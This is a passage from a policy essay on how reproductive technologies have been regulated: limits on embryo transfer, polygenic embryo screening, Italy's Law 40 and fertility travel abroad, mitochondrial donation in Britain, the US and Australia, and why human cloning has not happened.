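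The limits also changed with each administration. President Obama lifted Bush's restriction in March 2009. In August 2010 a federal judge stopped all funding for the research because of the Dickey-Wicker amendment. According to Scientific American, this left scientists with tighter rules than under Bush until an appeals court suspended the order a few weeks later. In January 2026 the NIH paused the approval of new stem cell lines while it asked whether other cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). Reprogrammed adult cells now do many of the same jobs, so a pause today would probably set research back less than one in 2001. American biologists still asked for the pause to end, according to *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026).

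### Twins, triplets and octuplets

Professional guidelines are harder to test than funding, because they usually follow what most members already want to do. Twin and triplet births offer a fair test. Carrying more than one baby greatly raises the risk of premature birth, and doctors can avoid most multiple pregnancies from IVF by transferring one embryo at a time. Several countries tried different ways to reduce the rate of multiple births.

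Transferring two embryos at once looks attractive to patients. Suppose each embryo independently has a 40 per cent chance of becoming a baby. Transferring both together raises the chance of a birth from 40 to 64 per cent, but both embryos survive in 16 per cent of attempts, so a quarter of the births are twins. Transferring them one after the other also gives 64 per cent, with almost no twins. This requires a second procedure and some months of waiting if the first transfer fails, and a patient who pays her own bills may well prefer the risk of twins. Many couples also like the idea of two children at once.

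From July 2003, Belgium's public health insurance paid the laboratory costs of up to six IVF cycles for women under 43, provided that clinics limited the number of embryos they transferred. A woman of 35 or younger could have only one embryo transferred in her first cycle, with looser limits for later attempts and older women. Supporters had calculated that savings on intensive care for premature twins would cover much of the expense.

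From 2009 Britain's HFEA set clinics a target for the maximum share of births that were multiple, which began at 24 per cent and fell in steps to 10. In the United States, the ASRM and its sister society for IVF clinics issued their first guidelines on how many embryos to transfer in 1998, allowing up to three for a young woman with good prospects. By 2004 they recommended no more than two for women under 35 and asked doctors to consider one. Later versions moved firmly towards one.

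| Country | Method | Multiple births after IVF, before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Public payment tied to embryo numbers, 2003 | About a quarter | Little more than a tenth within a few years |
| Britain | Regulator's target, 2009 | About 25 per cent | 6 per cent about a decade later |
| United States | Professional guidelines, from 1998 | Nearly 40 per cent in the late 1990s | About 30 per cent in 2010, about 5 per cent in the early 2020s |
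| Australia | Professional guidance and public funding | About a fifth around 2000 | Below 3 per cent |

These figures are rounded, and the Belgian ones count pregnancies rather than births. Belgium halved its rate almost at once, too fast for better laboratory methods to explain much of the change, and patients' overall chances of pregnancy hardly fell. Britain's rate fell over about ten years, and better embryo freezing contributed to the decline along with the target.

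The American guidelines had a limited effect. Triplets and larger sets fell from about 7 per cent of IVF births to below 2 per cent in little over a decade, while the share of twins stayed near 30 per cent. Doctors and patients agreed that triplets were a disaster, and the guidelines gave them a shared limit on how many embryos to transfer, but they did not agree about twins. Twins became much rarer only in the 2010s, when freezing and longer embryo culture made transferring one embryo nearly as likely to succeed as transferring two. Payment seems to have mattered in the United States as well. In 2002 Tarun Jain and colleagues found that clinics in states where insurers had to cover IVF transferred fewer embryos per cycle and had fewer pregnancies with three or more fetuses.

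The best-known breach of the guidelines came in January 2009, when a 33-year-old Californian who already had six children gave birth to eight more. Her doctor, Michael Kamrava, had transferred twelve embryos, although the guideline for a woman of her age was two. No federal or state law limited the number of embryos a doctor could transfer. The ASRM expelled him that October, but an expelled doctor can go on practising. The Medical Board of California, a state authority, ended his practice in 2011 by revoking his licence after finding gross negligence in his care of patients. Legislators in Georgia and Missouri proposed legal limits on embryo numbers, but neither state adopted one.

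The octuplets were an extreme case, and professional disapproval probably helped prevent others like it. Very few doctors wanted to do what Kamrava had done. The profession found it much harder to eliminate twin births, which clinics and paying patients both had reasons to accept.

### Selling polygenic scores

Self-regulation is harder with polygenic screening, because the profession has advised against it but companies outside the profession sell it. Genomic Prediction, a firm in New Jersey, was among the first to offer it, and the first known baby from an embryo chosen this way was born in 2020. Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight followed. None of them needed FDA approval for the scores, because American laboratories may sell tests that they design and run themselves. The FDA tried to extend its oversight to such tests, but a federal court struck down its rule in March 2025. *Finance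 and fertility forty years after Warnock* links the growth of embryo selection to venture capital, which brings Silicon Valley's taste for rapid disruption into reproductive medicine.

If a genetic score accounts for 5 per cent of the differences in IQ between people, a buyer who chooses the highest-scoring of five embryos can expect a gain of a little under 3 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (15 times the square root of 0.05). Embryos of the same couple vary less than strangers do, and their predictions have a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. The highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the family's mean, or about 2.8 points. If the score accounted for 15 per cent of the differences, the expected gain would be nearly 5 points. Ehud Karavani,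 Shai Carmi and colleagues modelled the choice in 2019 and estimated gains of about 2.5 points for IQ and 2.5 centimetres for height.

In practice the gain would often be smaller. The embryo with the best score may fail to implant, and many older patients have only one or two embryos to choose from. Most of the scores also come from data on people of European descent and predict less well for everyone else.

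Disease scores look better in relative terms. Todd Lencz, Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2021 that choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five could cut the risk of schizophrenia by about 45 per cent. But schizophrenia affects only about one person in a hundred, so the risk would fall from about 1 per cent to about 0.55 per cent, and about 220 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. Families with an affected parent or sibling start from a higher risk and would gain more. All of these estimates are based on adults whose DNA and health are already known. Nobody has yet followed children chosen by score to the age at which most of the diseases appear.

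A policy committee of the European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unproven and unethical in 2022, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that it was not ready for clinical use. The ASRM reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. The obvious way for the ASRM to influence the practice is through clinics, since a company cannot score an embryo until an embryologist has removed cells from it. But the ASRM's statement is only advice, and a clinic that ignores it breaks no law. The companies selling the scores aren't members and have no reputation within the profession to lose. It is too early to know whether fewer clinics now work with them.

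Egg freezing suggests that doubts of this kind do not hold a popular service back for long. A reply in BioNews to Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, notes that the ASRM considered the procedure experimental until 2012, while its use in Britain had been growing by 25 to 30 per cent a year. British clinics carried out 2,567 cycles in 2019 and 6,932 in 2023. The reply, which argues for allowing polygenic screening, treats this history as a sign that regulators are often too cautious. The history is also evidence that patients took up egg freezing before experts had finished assessing it.

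Some British couples send genetic data from their embryos, but not the embryos themselves, to American companies that rank them. A licensed British clinic may check embryos for the wrong number of chromosomes even if no disease runs in the family, and the couple can then ask the laboratory for the raw genetic file. The clinic may not act on the company's ranking, but the couple know which embryo came first.

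Thompson maintains that patients have no automatic right to their embryos' full raw data. The reply in BioNews disputes this, because British data protection law gives people access to genetic information about themselves. Neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, has given definitive guidance on whether an embryo's DNA counts as information about its parents. If the parents win the argument, the HFEA will be able to stop its clinics from acting on the scores but will have little control over who obtains them.

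## National bans and treatment abroad

A British couple can have their embryos ranked in New Jersey without leaving home, because only a data file has to be sent. Most other forbidden treatments are performed on the patient's body, so the patient has to travel. A national ban on these treatments stops some people and sends others abroad, and its effect depends on how many go. Some germline-editing firms now act on Friedman's rule that one willing country is enough, which implies that a ban mostly moves a practice elsewhere. Italy is a good test of this, because in 2004 its parliament banned treatments that clinics a short flight away kept offering.

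### Italy's Law 40

Before 2004, Italy had hardly any rules on fertility treatment. *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction* describes a highly competitive commercial market with little supervision. Judges settled disputes about paternity, posthumous insemination and surrogate mothers without a statute, and often reached different answers. Every earlier bill had failed because supporters of strict control and supporters of minimal rules could not agree. Law 40, passed in February 2004, was among the most restrictive in Europe.

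*20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* traces the law's prohibitions to Catholic ethics and to the view that an embryo has a moral status close to that of a person. The law allowed treatment only for infertile opposite-sex couples, with both partners alive and of childbearing age. That excluded single people, same-sex couples, and fertile couples who carried a serious inherited disease and wanted embryo testing. The law also banned donor eggs, donor sperm, surrogacy and experiments on embryos. Laboratories could create no more than three embryos per cycle, could not freeze or discard any, and had to provide all of them for transfer at once. A clinic that collected ten eggs could therefore fertilise only three. If no pregnancy followed, the next attempt required either another course of hormones or eggs frozen from the first.

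Opponents forced a referendum on four parts of the law in June 2005. Catholic bishops urged people not to vote, and only about a quarter of voters turned out. The result needed a turnout of half to count, so the law stayed in place, as *The New Italian Guidelines for Assisted Reproduction Technologies (ART)* recounts.

The law's measured effect on IVF itself was smaller than one might expect. *Assisted Reproductive Technology without Embryo Discarding or Freezing in Women ≥40 Years* (Ragni and colleagues) compares 1,861 cycles in seven Italian clinics before and after the law. Pregnancies per egg collection fell from 27 to 24.2 per cent, and multiple pregnancies from 25.8 to 20.9 per cent. Chance could explain both differences, but the study was too small to rule out real harm. If about half the cycles fell on each side of the law, the true change in the pregnancy rate could have been from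 a fall of nearly 7 percentage points to a rise of about 1.

Counting pregnancies per collection also leaves out probably the main loss, which was that a couple with six good embryos could no longer freeze some and try again without another collection. Nobody measured at the time how many fewer births resulted because, as *Contribution of cryopreservation to the cumulative live birth rate* explains, the Italian register held only summary data, which could not link fresh and frozen attempts.

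Opponents of Italy's law did better in court than at the ballot box. *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* counts more than 30 legal challenges. In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and allowed embryos to be frozen when necessary to protect women's health. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a couple who carried cystic fibrosis. It found Italian law incoherent because they could not test an embryo for the disease but could abort an affected fetus. The Constitutional Court lifted the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014 and allowed such couples to test embryos in 2015.

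| What Law 40 forbade | How long the ban lasted |
|---|---|
| More than three embryos, and freezing | 5 years, until 2009 |
| Donor eggs and sperm | 10 years, until 2014 |
| Treatment for fertile carriers of serious genetic disease | 11 years, until 2015 |
| Treatment for single people and same-sex couples | Still in force |
| Surrogacy | Still in force, and extended to surrogacy abroad in 2024 |
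| Research on embryos | Still in force |

### Who travelled and who stayed

*Cross border reproductive care in six European countries* (Françoise Shenfield and colleagues, 2010), a survey for the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, has the best count of patients who crossed a border. Forty-six clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland volunteered. For one month, their foreign patients filled in a questionnaire about themselves, the treatment they wanted and their reasons for leaving home. The clinics collected 1,230 forms from residents of 49 countries.

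Italians were the largest group, at 31.8 per cent, followed by Germans (14.4), Dutch (12.1) and French (8.7). Among the Italians, 70.6 per cent gave legal reasons for travelling, compared with 80.2 per cent of the Germans, whose country forbids egg donation. British patients complained more often than others about access to treatment at home.

At 1,230 forms a month, the 46 clinics alone would provide nearly 15,000 treatments a year. *Commercial Surrogacy* cites an estimate for 2010 of 24,000 to 30,000 cross-border cycles a year within Europe, involving 11,000 to 14,000 patients. If the Italian share of these patients was the same as in the survey, 3,500 to 4,500 Italians went abroad each year, 2,500 to 3,100 of them because of the law. These figures are rough, because the clinics volunteered and Italian patients may have favoured the six countries in the survey. The number going abroad was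 small compared with the tens of thousands of couples who had IVF in Italy each year, but it was a large share of those who needed something the law forbade.

Some Italians had already gone abroad for treatment before the 2004 law. CECOS, an association of Italian fertility clinics, asked foreign clinics about their Italian patients and reported that the number rose several-fold within about two years of the law. Its members were losing business to those clinics and wanted the law changed, so they had reason to overstate the rise, but the number very likely did increase.

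Shenfield and colleagues could question only people who had managed to travel. Nobody surveyed the couples who stayed at home, so the number Law 40 stopped is unknown. They were likely to be couples who couldn't afford treatment abroad or had trouble arranging it. A cycle with donor eggs abroad cost several thousand euros before flights, hotels and unpaid leave, and help from patients' own health systems varied. *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union* adds that patients often do most of the research themselves, much of it online. A well-paid couple in Milan could pay for treatment abroad, but a couple on low wages who spoke only Italian would have found the ban close to absolute.

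The end of the donor ban shows how much demand had gone abroad or unmet. According to *Exploring the pros and cons of new approaches for gamete cross-border donation*, Italian clinics carried out more than 16,000 donor-egg cycles in the years after the 2014 ruling. Few Italian women donate, so the clinics import most of the eggs, largely from Spain, where Italian patients used to travel for treatment.

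People also go abroad for cheaper treatment, whether or not their own country bans it. At one American hospital, *Incidence of cross-border reproductive care and pregnancy outcomes* found that 24.2 per cent of the 95 patients who had conceived by IVF had gone to another country for it, mainly Panama, although nothing they needed was illegal at home. *ART in Europe, 2019* reports 33,003 cross-border cycles in thirteen countries that year. Cost was the main reason, given by 43 per cent of patients, while 13.8 per cent said the treatment was illegal at home. The share citing the law had been 21.1 per cent a year earlier, and such a large change suggests that the data are poor. Still, it would make sense for a smaller share to cite the law after Italy, the largest source of patients in 2010, legalised most of the treatments Italians had travelled for.

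A task force of the European fertility society recommended in 2008 that countries loosen their rules so that fewer patients had to go abroad. Italy instead tightened its rules on surrogacy. Since late 2024, Italians who hire a surrogate mother abroad have faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to a million euros. Such a law could deter people who would travel to avoid an ordinary ban, because they return with a child whose foreign birth certificate makes the offence easier to detect. It is too early to know how many people it deters.

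### Britain's path to mitochondrial donation

Law 40 forbade treatments that already worked, whereas mitochondrial donation was still experimental when governments began to decide about it. They were therefore choosing both whether it would reach patients and how fast.

The HFEA licensed laboratory research on pronuclear transfer in 2005, and the 2008 amendments gave ministers the power to allow it in clinics later. In February 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA for a scientific review. HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) describes what followed. The first panel reported in April 2011 that it had seen no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but listed experiments that should be finished before anyone treated a patient. In 2012 the HFEA held public workshops, commissioned a representative survey, and ran an open consultation and a patient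 focus group. People were generally supportive but worried about safety and the role of the egg donor. A second review came in 2013, and a third in 2014 alongside a government consultation on draft regulations.

The 2014 panel still considered some experiments critical. Parliament voted anyway in February 2015, by 382 to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords, on the understanding that the HFEA would license nobody until the work was done. Pronuclear transfer and its close relative, maternal spindle transfer, which moves the nuclear DNA before fertilisation, carry a few of the mother's mitochondria into the donor's egg, usually less than 2 per cent of the total. The next year three research groups published a worrying result. When they grew stem cells from embryos made this way, the mother's mitochondria multiplied in some of the cell lines, in a few cases until they had almost replaced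 the donor's. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) gives the counts as one line in eight, one in five and three in eighteen, which is five in 31 overall, or about 16 per cent.

The 2016 panel could not rule out the same reversion in a child. It recommended "cautious" use, and only for women whose embryos would nearly all carry so much faulty mitochondrial DNA that embryo testing would not help. The Scientist's *U.K. Moves Forward With Three-Parent IVF* reports that the HFEA approved the first clinic licence, for Newcastle, on 16 March 2017.

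| Step | Date | Time since the first review |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific review | April 2011 | – |
| Parliament approves the regulations | February 2015 | 3 years 10 months |
| Regulations come into force | October 2015 | 4 years 6 months |
| First clinic licence | March 2017 | 5 years 11 months |
| HFEA confirms first births | May 2023 | 12 years 1 month |
| Newcastle team publishes results | July 2025 | 14 years 3 months |

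Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that 25 women had eggs collected for the procedure and 22 reached the stage of fertilisation. Three of the 22 had no normally fertilised eggs, and eight became pregnant. By publication, eight babies had been born, including identical twins, and one pregnancy was still under way.

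A standard blood test at birth found none of the mother's faulty mitochondria in five of the babies. The other three had 5, 12 and 16 per cent. All three levels were well below the 30 per cent above which the clinic prefers to reject embryos when it uses embryo testing, and the roughly 60 per cent above which the risk of symptoms rises. But spare embryos from the programme averaged just over 1 per cent and never exceeded 3.9, so the surgery alone is unlikely to explain a level of 16 per cent. In at least two babies, the mother's share of the mitochondria had probably increased after the transfer. Hyslop and colleagues therefore call the treatment a way of reducing risk.

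McFarland and colleagues also report that all the children are developing normally. One had a heart-rhythm disorder and high blood fats, which doctors treated successfully, and another had brief muscle jerks that stopped on their own. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor in Oregon, points out in Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique* that the level of mutated mitochondrial DNA in blood and urine may not reflect the level in other organs, and may change with age.

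The Newcastle figures also help to explain why so few women have had the treatment. Between 2017 and 2025 doctors referred 196 women to the clinic. The HFEA approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four more were pending. The clinic presumably did not submit applications it expected to fail, and the case-by-case approvals may have put some women off. Embryo testing, which needs no approval for each patient, was offered to 36 women, as many as applied for donation. Many others withdrew after counselling, conceived naturally or could not have IVF for medical reasons. According to Editorji's commentary *UK achieves 8 healthy births with mitochondrial donation*, officials had projected 150 births a year. Even if every referred woman had given birth once, the programme would have produced only about 25 a year.

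### The American rider and the first birth

In the United States, clinics could still apply to the FDA for permission to run a trial, and in February 2014 its advisers spent two days discussing whether to allow one. Congress ended the discussion in December 2015 by passing a budget with a rider introduced by Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on any application for a trial that would deliberately create or alter a human embryo so that its descendants inherit the change.

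Unlike the Dickey-Wicker amendment, Aderholt's rider stops privately funded work, because no trial of this kind may lawfully begin without an application to the FDA, and the FDA must treat the application as if it had never arrived. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* notes that the agency is not even allowed to acknowledge receipt.

Two months later, in February 2016, an expert committee commissioned by the FDA concluded that cautious trials would be ethical if doctors transferred only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The rider prevented the FDA from acting on this advice. OPB's *Oregon researchers frustrated by federal genetic testing block* describes a team at Oregon Health & Science University that had been about to submit a study.

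The world's first baby from the technique was conceived before the rider passed. A Jordanian couple had lost two children, one at six years old and the other at eight months, to Leigh syndrome, a fatal mitochondrial disease. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York performed spindle transfer on five of the woman's eggs. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* reports that four grew into embryos ready for transfer, but only one had normal chromosomes. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the clinic shipped the embryos to its branch in Guadalajara, Mexico, for the transfer, and the woman returned to New York to give birth. An ethics board in Mexico had approved the work, but none in the United States had.

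The dates do not fit the common claim that this case proves the rider drove the technique abroad. A boy born near term on 6 April 2016 must have been an embryo in the womb by the summer of 2015, months before Congress voted. Zhang avoided the FDA's older demand for an application. A member of the team said they had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules", but the paper on Mexican law concludes that the procedure broke federal regulations there. The case therefore supports a slightly different form of Friedman's argument, in which a doctor can go even to a country that forbids the procedure if the authorities there are not checking for it.

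The boy's tissues carried between 2.36 and 9.23 per cent faulty mitochondria, according to *Mitochondrial replacement by genome transfer in human oocytes*, and he was healthy at seven months. His parents then declined further testing unless it would benefit him. That is their right, but doctors have therefore learned almost nothing from this first case about what happens to the proportion of faulty mitochondria as a child grows.

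In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left the rider out of his draft budget. Aderholt proposed it again, saying there were "too many unknowns", and the committee restored it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research in ag bill* (2019) quotes Nita Lowey, who objected that the rider denied every application regardless of merit. She and Bishop nevertheless accepted it, Bishop as a safeguard until the committees responsible for policy acted, which they have not done. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same prohibition in the 2027 budget bill that the House passed on 4 June 2026.

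Meanwhile, doctors in Ukraine and Greece offered the technique to a larger group of patients, women with healthy mitochondria who could not conceive, on the theory that the contents of a young donor's egg might rejuvenate an older egg. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, which summarises a 2026 investigation in *Nature*, names clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine that charge more than £5,000 per transfer for it. The investigation found no good evidence that it works. Britain allows the technique only against disease, and the United States does not allow it at all, but neither rule stops women from travelling abroad for it.

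### Australia's staged trial

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 with Maeve's Law, named after a girl with mitochondrial disease. It could draw on Britain's reviews, and chose to go more slowly than Britain had. According to *Advancement in assisted reproductive technology*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the law allows only research and a trial at one clinic, with up to 15 million Australian dollars of public money. In March 2023 the government chose a team led by Monash University.

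Monash University's *Progress* lists three stages: laboratory training, training for the trial, and the trial itself. Each stage needs approval from an ethics committee and a licence from a national committee, so the Monash team needs six approvals to treat its first patient with one technique. It must get separate approvals for pronuclear transfer and for spindle transfer.

It received the first licence in November 2025, more than three years after the law passed, and has since begun practising spindle transfer on donated eggs. Its forecast for the trial has slipped from mid-2026 to late 2027. Monash University's *June 2026 update* (2026) attributes the delay to a process new to everyone involved, and reports that the second application is moving faster than the first. If the latest forecast holds, Australia will have taken more than five years from legalisation to a first patient. Britain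 took 17 months from regulations in force to a licensed clinic, although it had no earlier programme to learn from. Mary Herbert, who helped develop the method in Newcastle, runs the Australian laboratory, so a lack of expertise can hardly explain the delay.

### Prudence and its cost

The case for Britain's pace rests mainly on the 2016 discovery that the mother's mitochondria could return. If Newcastle had begun treating women as soon as Parliament voted, it could not have warned them of this risk. In one of the six babies born in the Greek pilot study of spindle transfer for infertility, 40 to 60 per cent of the mitochondria came from the mother. That did no harm, because the mothers in the study had healthy mitochondria, but in a family with Leigh syndrome it might have produced a sick child. In *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (2026), Nuno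 Costa-Borges, who ran that pilot, and Wells still question how reliably the technique prevents disease.

But six years was too long for some women. A woman who was 33 at the first review was 39 when Newcastle got its licence, an age at which IVF often fails. Of the 21 women in the Newcastle study who had a baby through donation or embryo testing, six had earlier given birth to an affected child. At the programme's later pace of about one baby a year, six years of waiting meant perhaps six fewer births. David Clancy of Lancaster University, a sceptic, notes in a comment for the Science Media Centre that women who wanted only to avoid the disease could have used a donor's egg or adopted. So the delay left most of these families without a child genetically related to the mother, and may have left some without any child.

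Regulation caused only part of the delay. The Newcastle team published its improved method in June 2016, after years of experiments that the first panel had requested. Even without a law, a careful clinic would hardly have started before then, so licensing itself added about nine months. Politicians consulted the public and changed the law while the laboratory work went on. On this evidence, the British approach up to 2017 looks prudent and seems to have added little delay.

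The years since then are harder to defend. Newcastle published nothing about its patients for eight years, although other doctors were already selling the technique and needed the data. British rules also forbid the clinic to test embryos for leftover faulty mitochondria after the transfer. Such tests might have detected the problem in the babies with 12 and 16 per cent. The regulations permit only two techniques, and in its 2022 discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments*, the HFEA complains that a third, polar body transfer, would be unlawful even if it worked better. The 2016 panel thought polar body transfer showed great promise for carrying over fewer of the mother's mitochondria.

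## Why no one has cloned a human being

Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, finds no scientific evidence that anyone has ever cloned a person, nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep. Italians who could not get donor eggs at home found them in Spain, and a New York doctor took mitochondrial donation to Mexico, but no doctor is known to have gone abroad to clone a person. Campaigners for a pause on AI cite this case, but it supports their argument only if rules helped prevent cloning. Biology, weak demand and the danger to scientists' careers could also explain why it hasn't happened. Until 2013 biology was enough to prevent it, because nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive for more than a few cell divisions.

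### Funding bans, laws and failed bills

About a week after news of Dolly broke in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked a national commission for advice. Alta Charo, a law professor who sat on the commission, recalls in Vice's *Twenty Years After Dolly the Sheep, We’re No Closer to Cloning Humans* that it advised against human cloning because the procedure was far too unsafe. In Britain, the HFEA soon declared that cloning needed a licence and that it would issue none for treatment, according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*.

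The British Parliament wrote the 1990 Act before Dolly and described embryos in terms of fertilisation, which cloning skips. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group opposed to cloning, asked the courts to rule that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, hoping to force the government to legislate. The High Court agreed in November 2001, and less than three weeks later Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts then reversed the ruling, which left Britain with both a licensing rule and a criminal ban.

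Congress has never passed a ban on human cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that argues for banning all human cloning, traces the bills that failed. Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first within days of the Dolly news, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000. In 1998 Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, proposed a $1 million fine for placing a cloned embryo in a womb, but her bill protected cloning for research. Neither bill came to a vote. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for a bill from Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, that would have banned creating any cloned embryo. The House passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it.

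Every one of these bills would have outlawed cloning a baby. They failed because the two sides disagreed about cloned embryos that were not meant to become babies, and each side preferred no law to the other's. Under a law like Feinstein's, a scientist could create a cloned embryo but would then have to freeze or destroy it, and opponents of embryo research would not vote for that. Supporters of stem cell research would not vote for Weldon's bill. In 2007, a bill that banned only the cloning of babies lost in the House by 204 to 213.

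Federal control therefore rests on a funding ban and a 1998 letter from the FDA. In the letter, the FDA told institutional review boards that anyone who wanted to clone a human being must apply for permission, and that it would refuse on safety grounds. In the mid-2010s, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only cloning to produce a baby. More than half the states have no law on the subject. The federal government still paid for the science closest to human cloning, and between 1991 and 2004 the NIH awarded more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on monkeys and other primates.

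### The missing treaty

The Council of Europe adopted a protocol in 1998 that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. By 2017 only 23 of its 47 member states had ratified it, according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017). In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (Center for Public Integrity, 2004), which draws on interviews with dozens of diplomats, describes a dispute much like the one in Congress. Nearly every country wanted to ban cloned babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican insisted that the treaty also cover research cloning. Britain, which had a growing stem cell industry, said it would never join such a treaty. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, blamed the Americans for losing the chance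 to make reproductive cloning illegal everywhere.

On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such incompatibility can therefore support the declaration without prohibiting any cloning.

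UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a binding convention. The group withdrew the idea as premature in 2009 and revived it in 2010. When Germany and Brazil said in 2010 that the time was not right, one committee member asked why they had thought it was right in 2001. The committee dropped the matter in 2011 and called for a ban again in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress in 2017.

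In 2004 UNESCO counted 21 countries with an explicit ban on reproductive cloning and eight more that read their existing laws as forbidding it, which left about 160 with neither. The highest count cited here, about 46 countries with formal bans, comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page that seems to be from later in the 2000s. That left roughly 150 without one. The number of bans has probably risen since.

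Either count makes the ban look weaker than it is. The countries with laws included Britain, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia, which had much of the world's expertise. Most countries without a law had no laboratory that could have tried; the United States was the important exception. China had only ministerial regulations in 2004, according to the country table in *Variations and voids*, but those too prohibited reproductive cloning.

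### The clones of 1997 to 2004

Both supporters and opponents expected a cloned child soon. The Center for Genetics and Society, which wanted a global ban, gave estimates ranging from "immediately" to five or ten years. Mark Sauer, a fertility specialist at Columbia University, told WIRED in 2001 that someone, somewhere would clone a human. According to Karpf, the same article followed a wealthy father who hoped to get his dead son back.

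Several people then announced attempts. Richard Seed, who had promised in 1998 to clone a person, seems to have done nothing. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, two fertility doctors, said they would produce a clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens told them to clone people, had founded a company called Clonaid about three months after the Dolly news. The FDA stopped the work at Clonaid's laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, so the 1998 letter had some force, and the company moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 clones. It refused to let anyone test the children, saying it was protecting their privacy, and hardly anyone believed its claims.

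The most respectable claim came from Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist who reported in *Science* in 2004 and 2005 that he had cloned human embryos and made stem cells from them. By December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent.

Regulators had little chance to stop anyone in those years. When the FDA closed a laboratory, its owners moved to another country and failed there, or at least never presented a cloned baby. Scientists with far better equipment were also failing to clone primates. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts.

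### Greely's puzzle

Greely argues that this explanation no longer held after 2013. That year Mitalipov's group cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells, partly by adding caffeine to the culture medium, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first cloned monkeys. Cloning a person had become more feasible than in 2001, when several people were promising to do it. The law had hardly changed, and many countries still had not banned human cloning, yet by February 2020 nobody had even announced an attempt.

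Human cloning still has likely customers. Parents still lose children, and there are more billionaires than there used to be, some of whom openly pursue immortality. There are also still young scientists who expect history to forgive them, as He Jiankui showed, although Greely thinks the prison sentence may have frightened some of the others. Greely would like to believe that experts persuaded the public that a clone is only a delayed twin, but he doubts it.

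Part of the answer may be that announcing a cloning attempt attracts less attention now. In 2001 a man with no results could get on television by promising a clone. After Hwang's fraud and Clonaid's claims about cloned babies it never showed, journalists had good reason to ask for proof. Zavos kept talking about his efforts until about 2008, but Greely writes that people had stopped listening by then. That would explain why the boasters went quiet, but not why nobody with real skill tried.

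### Nine hundred monkey embryos

In cloning, an egg has only a few days to reset the chemical marks that control which genes a body cell's nucleus uses, so that the nucleus can direct the growth of a whole animal. The reset is usually incomplete. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, compared cloned monkey embryos with ordinary ones and found that the clones had lost many of the marks that normally distinguish the mother's copy of a gene from the father's. The clones' placentas were overgrown and calcified. Most of the cloned rhesus fetuses died around day 40 of pregnancy, while losses among ordinary laboratory-fertilised fetuses peaked around day 140.

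Cloning is also difficult in primates because the proteins that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides lie very close to the egg's own chromosomes. Scientists easily destroy these proteins when they remove the chromosomes.

Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, of which 29 grew into embryos that the team transferred. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* points out that the success rate is therefore 0.36 per cent if counted from the eggs, or 3.4 per cent if counted from the transferred embryos. For most mammals it is still between 1 and 3 per cent, although cattle do better. The results for monkeys come mainly from Shanghai. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) followed up the first births there.

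| Monkeys cloned | Embryos transferred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | About 80 | Two live births |
| Gene-edited long-tailed macaques, 2019 | 325 | Five monkeys |
| Rhesus macaques, standard method, 2024 | 484 | One birth; the infant died within a day |
| Rhesus macaques, outer cells replaced, 2024 | 11 | One healthy male, alive after two years |

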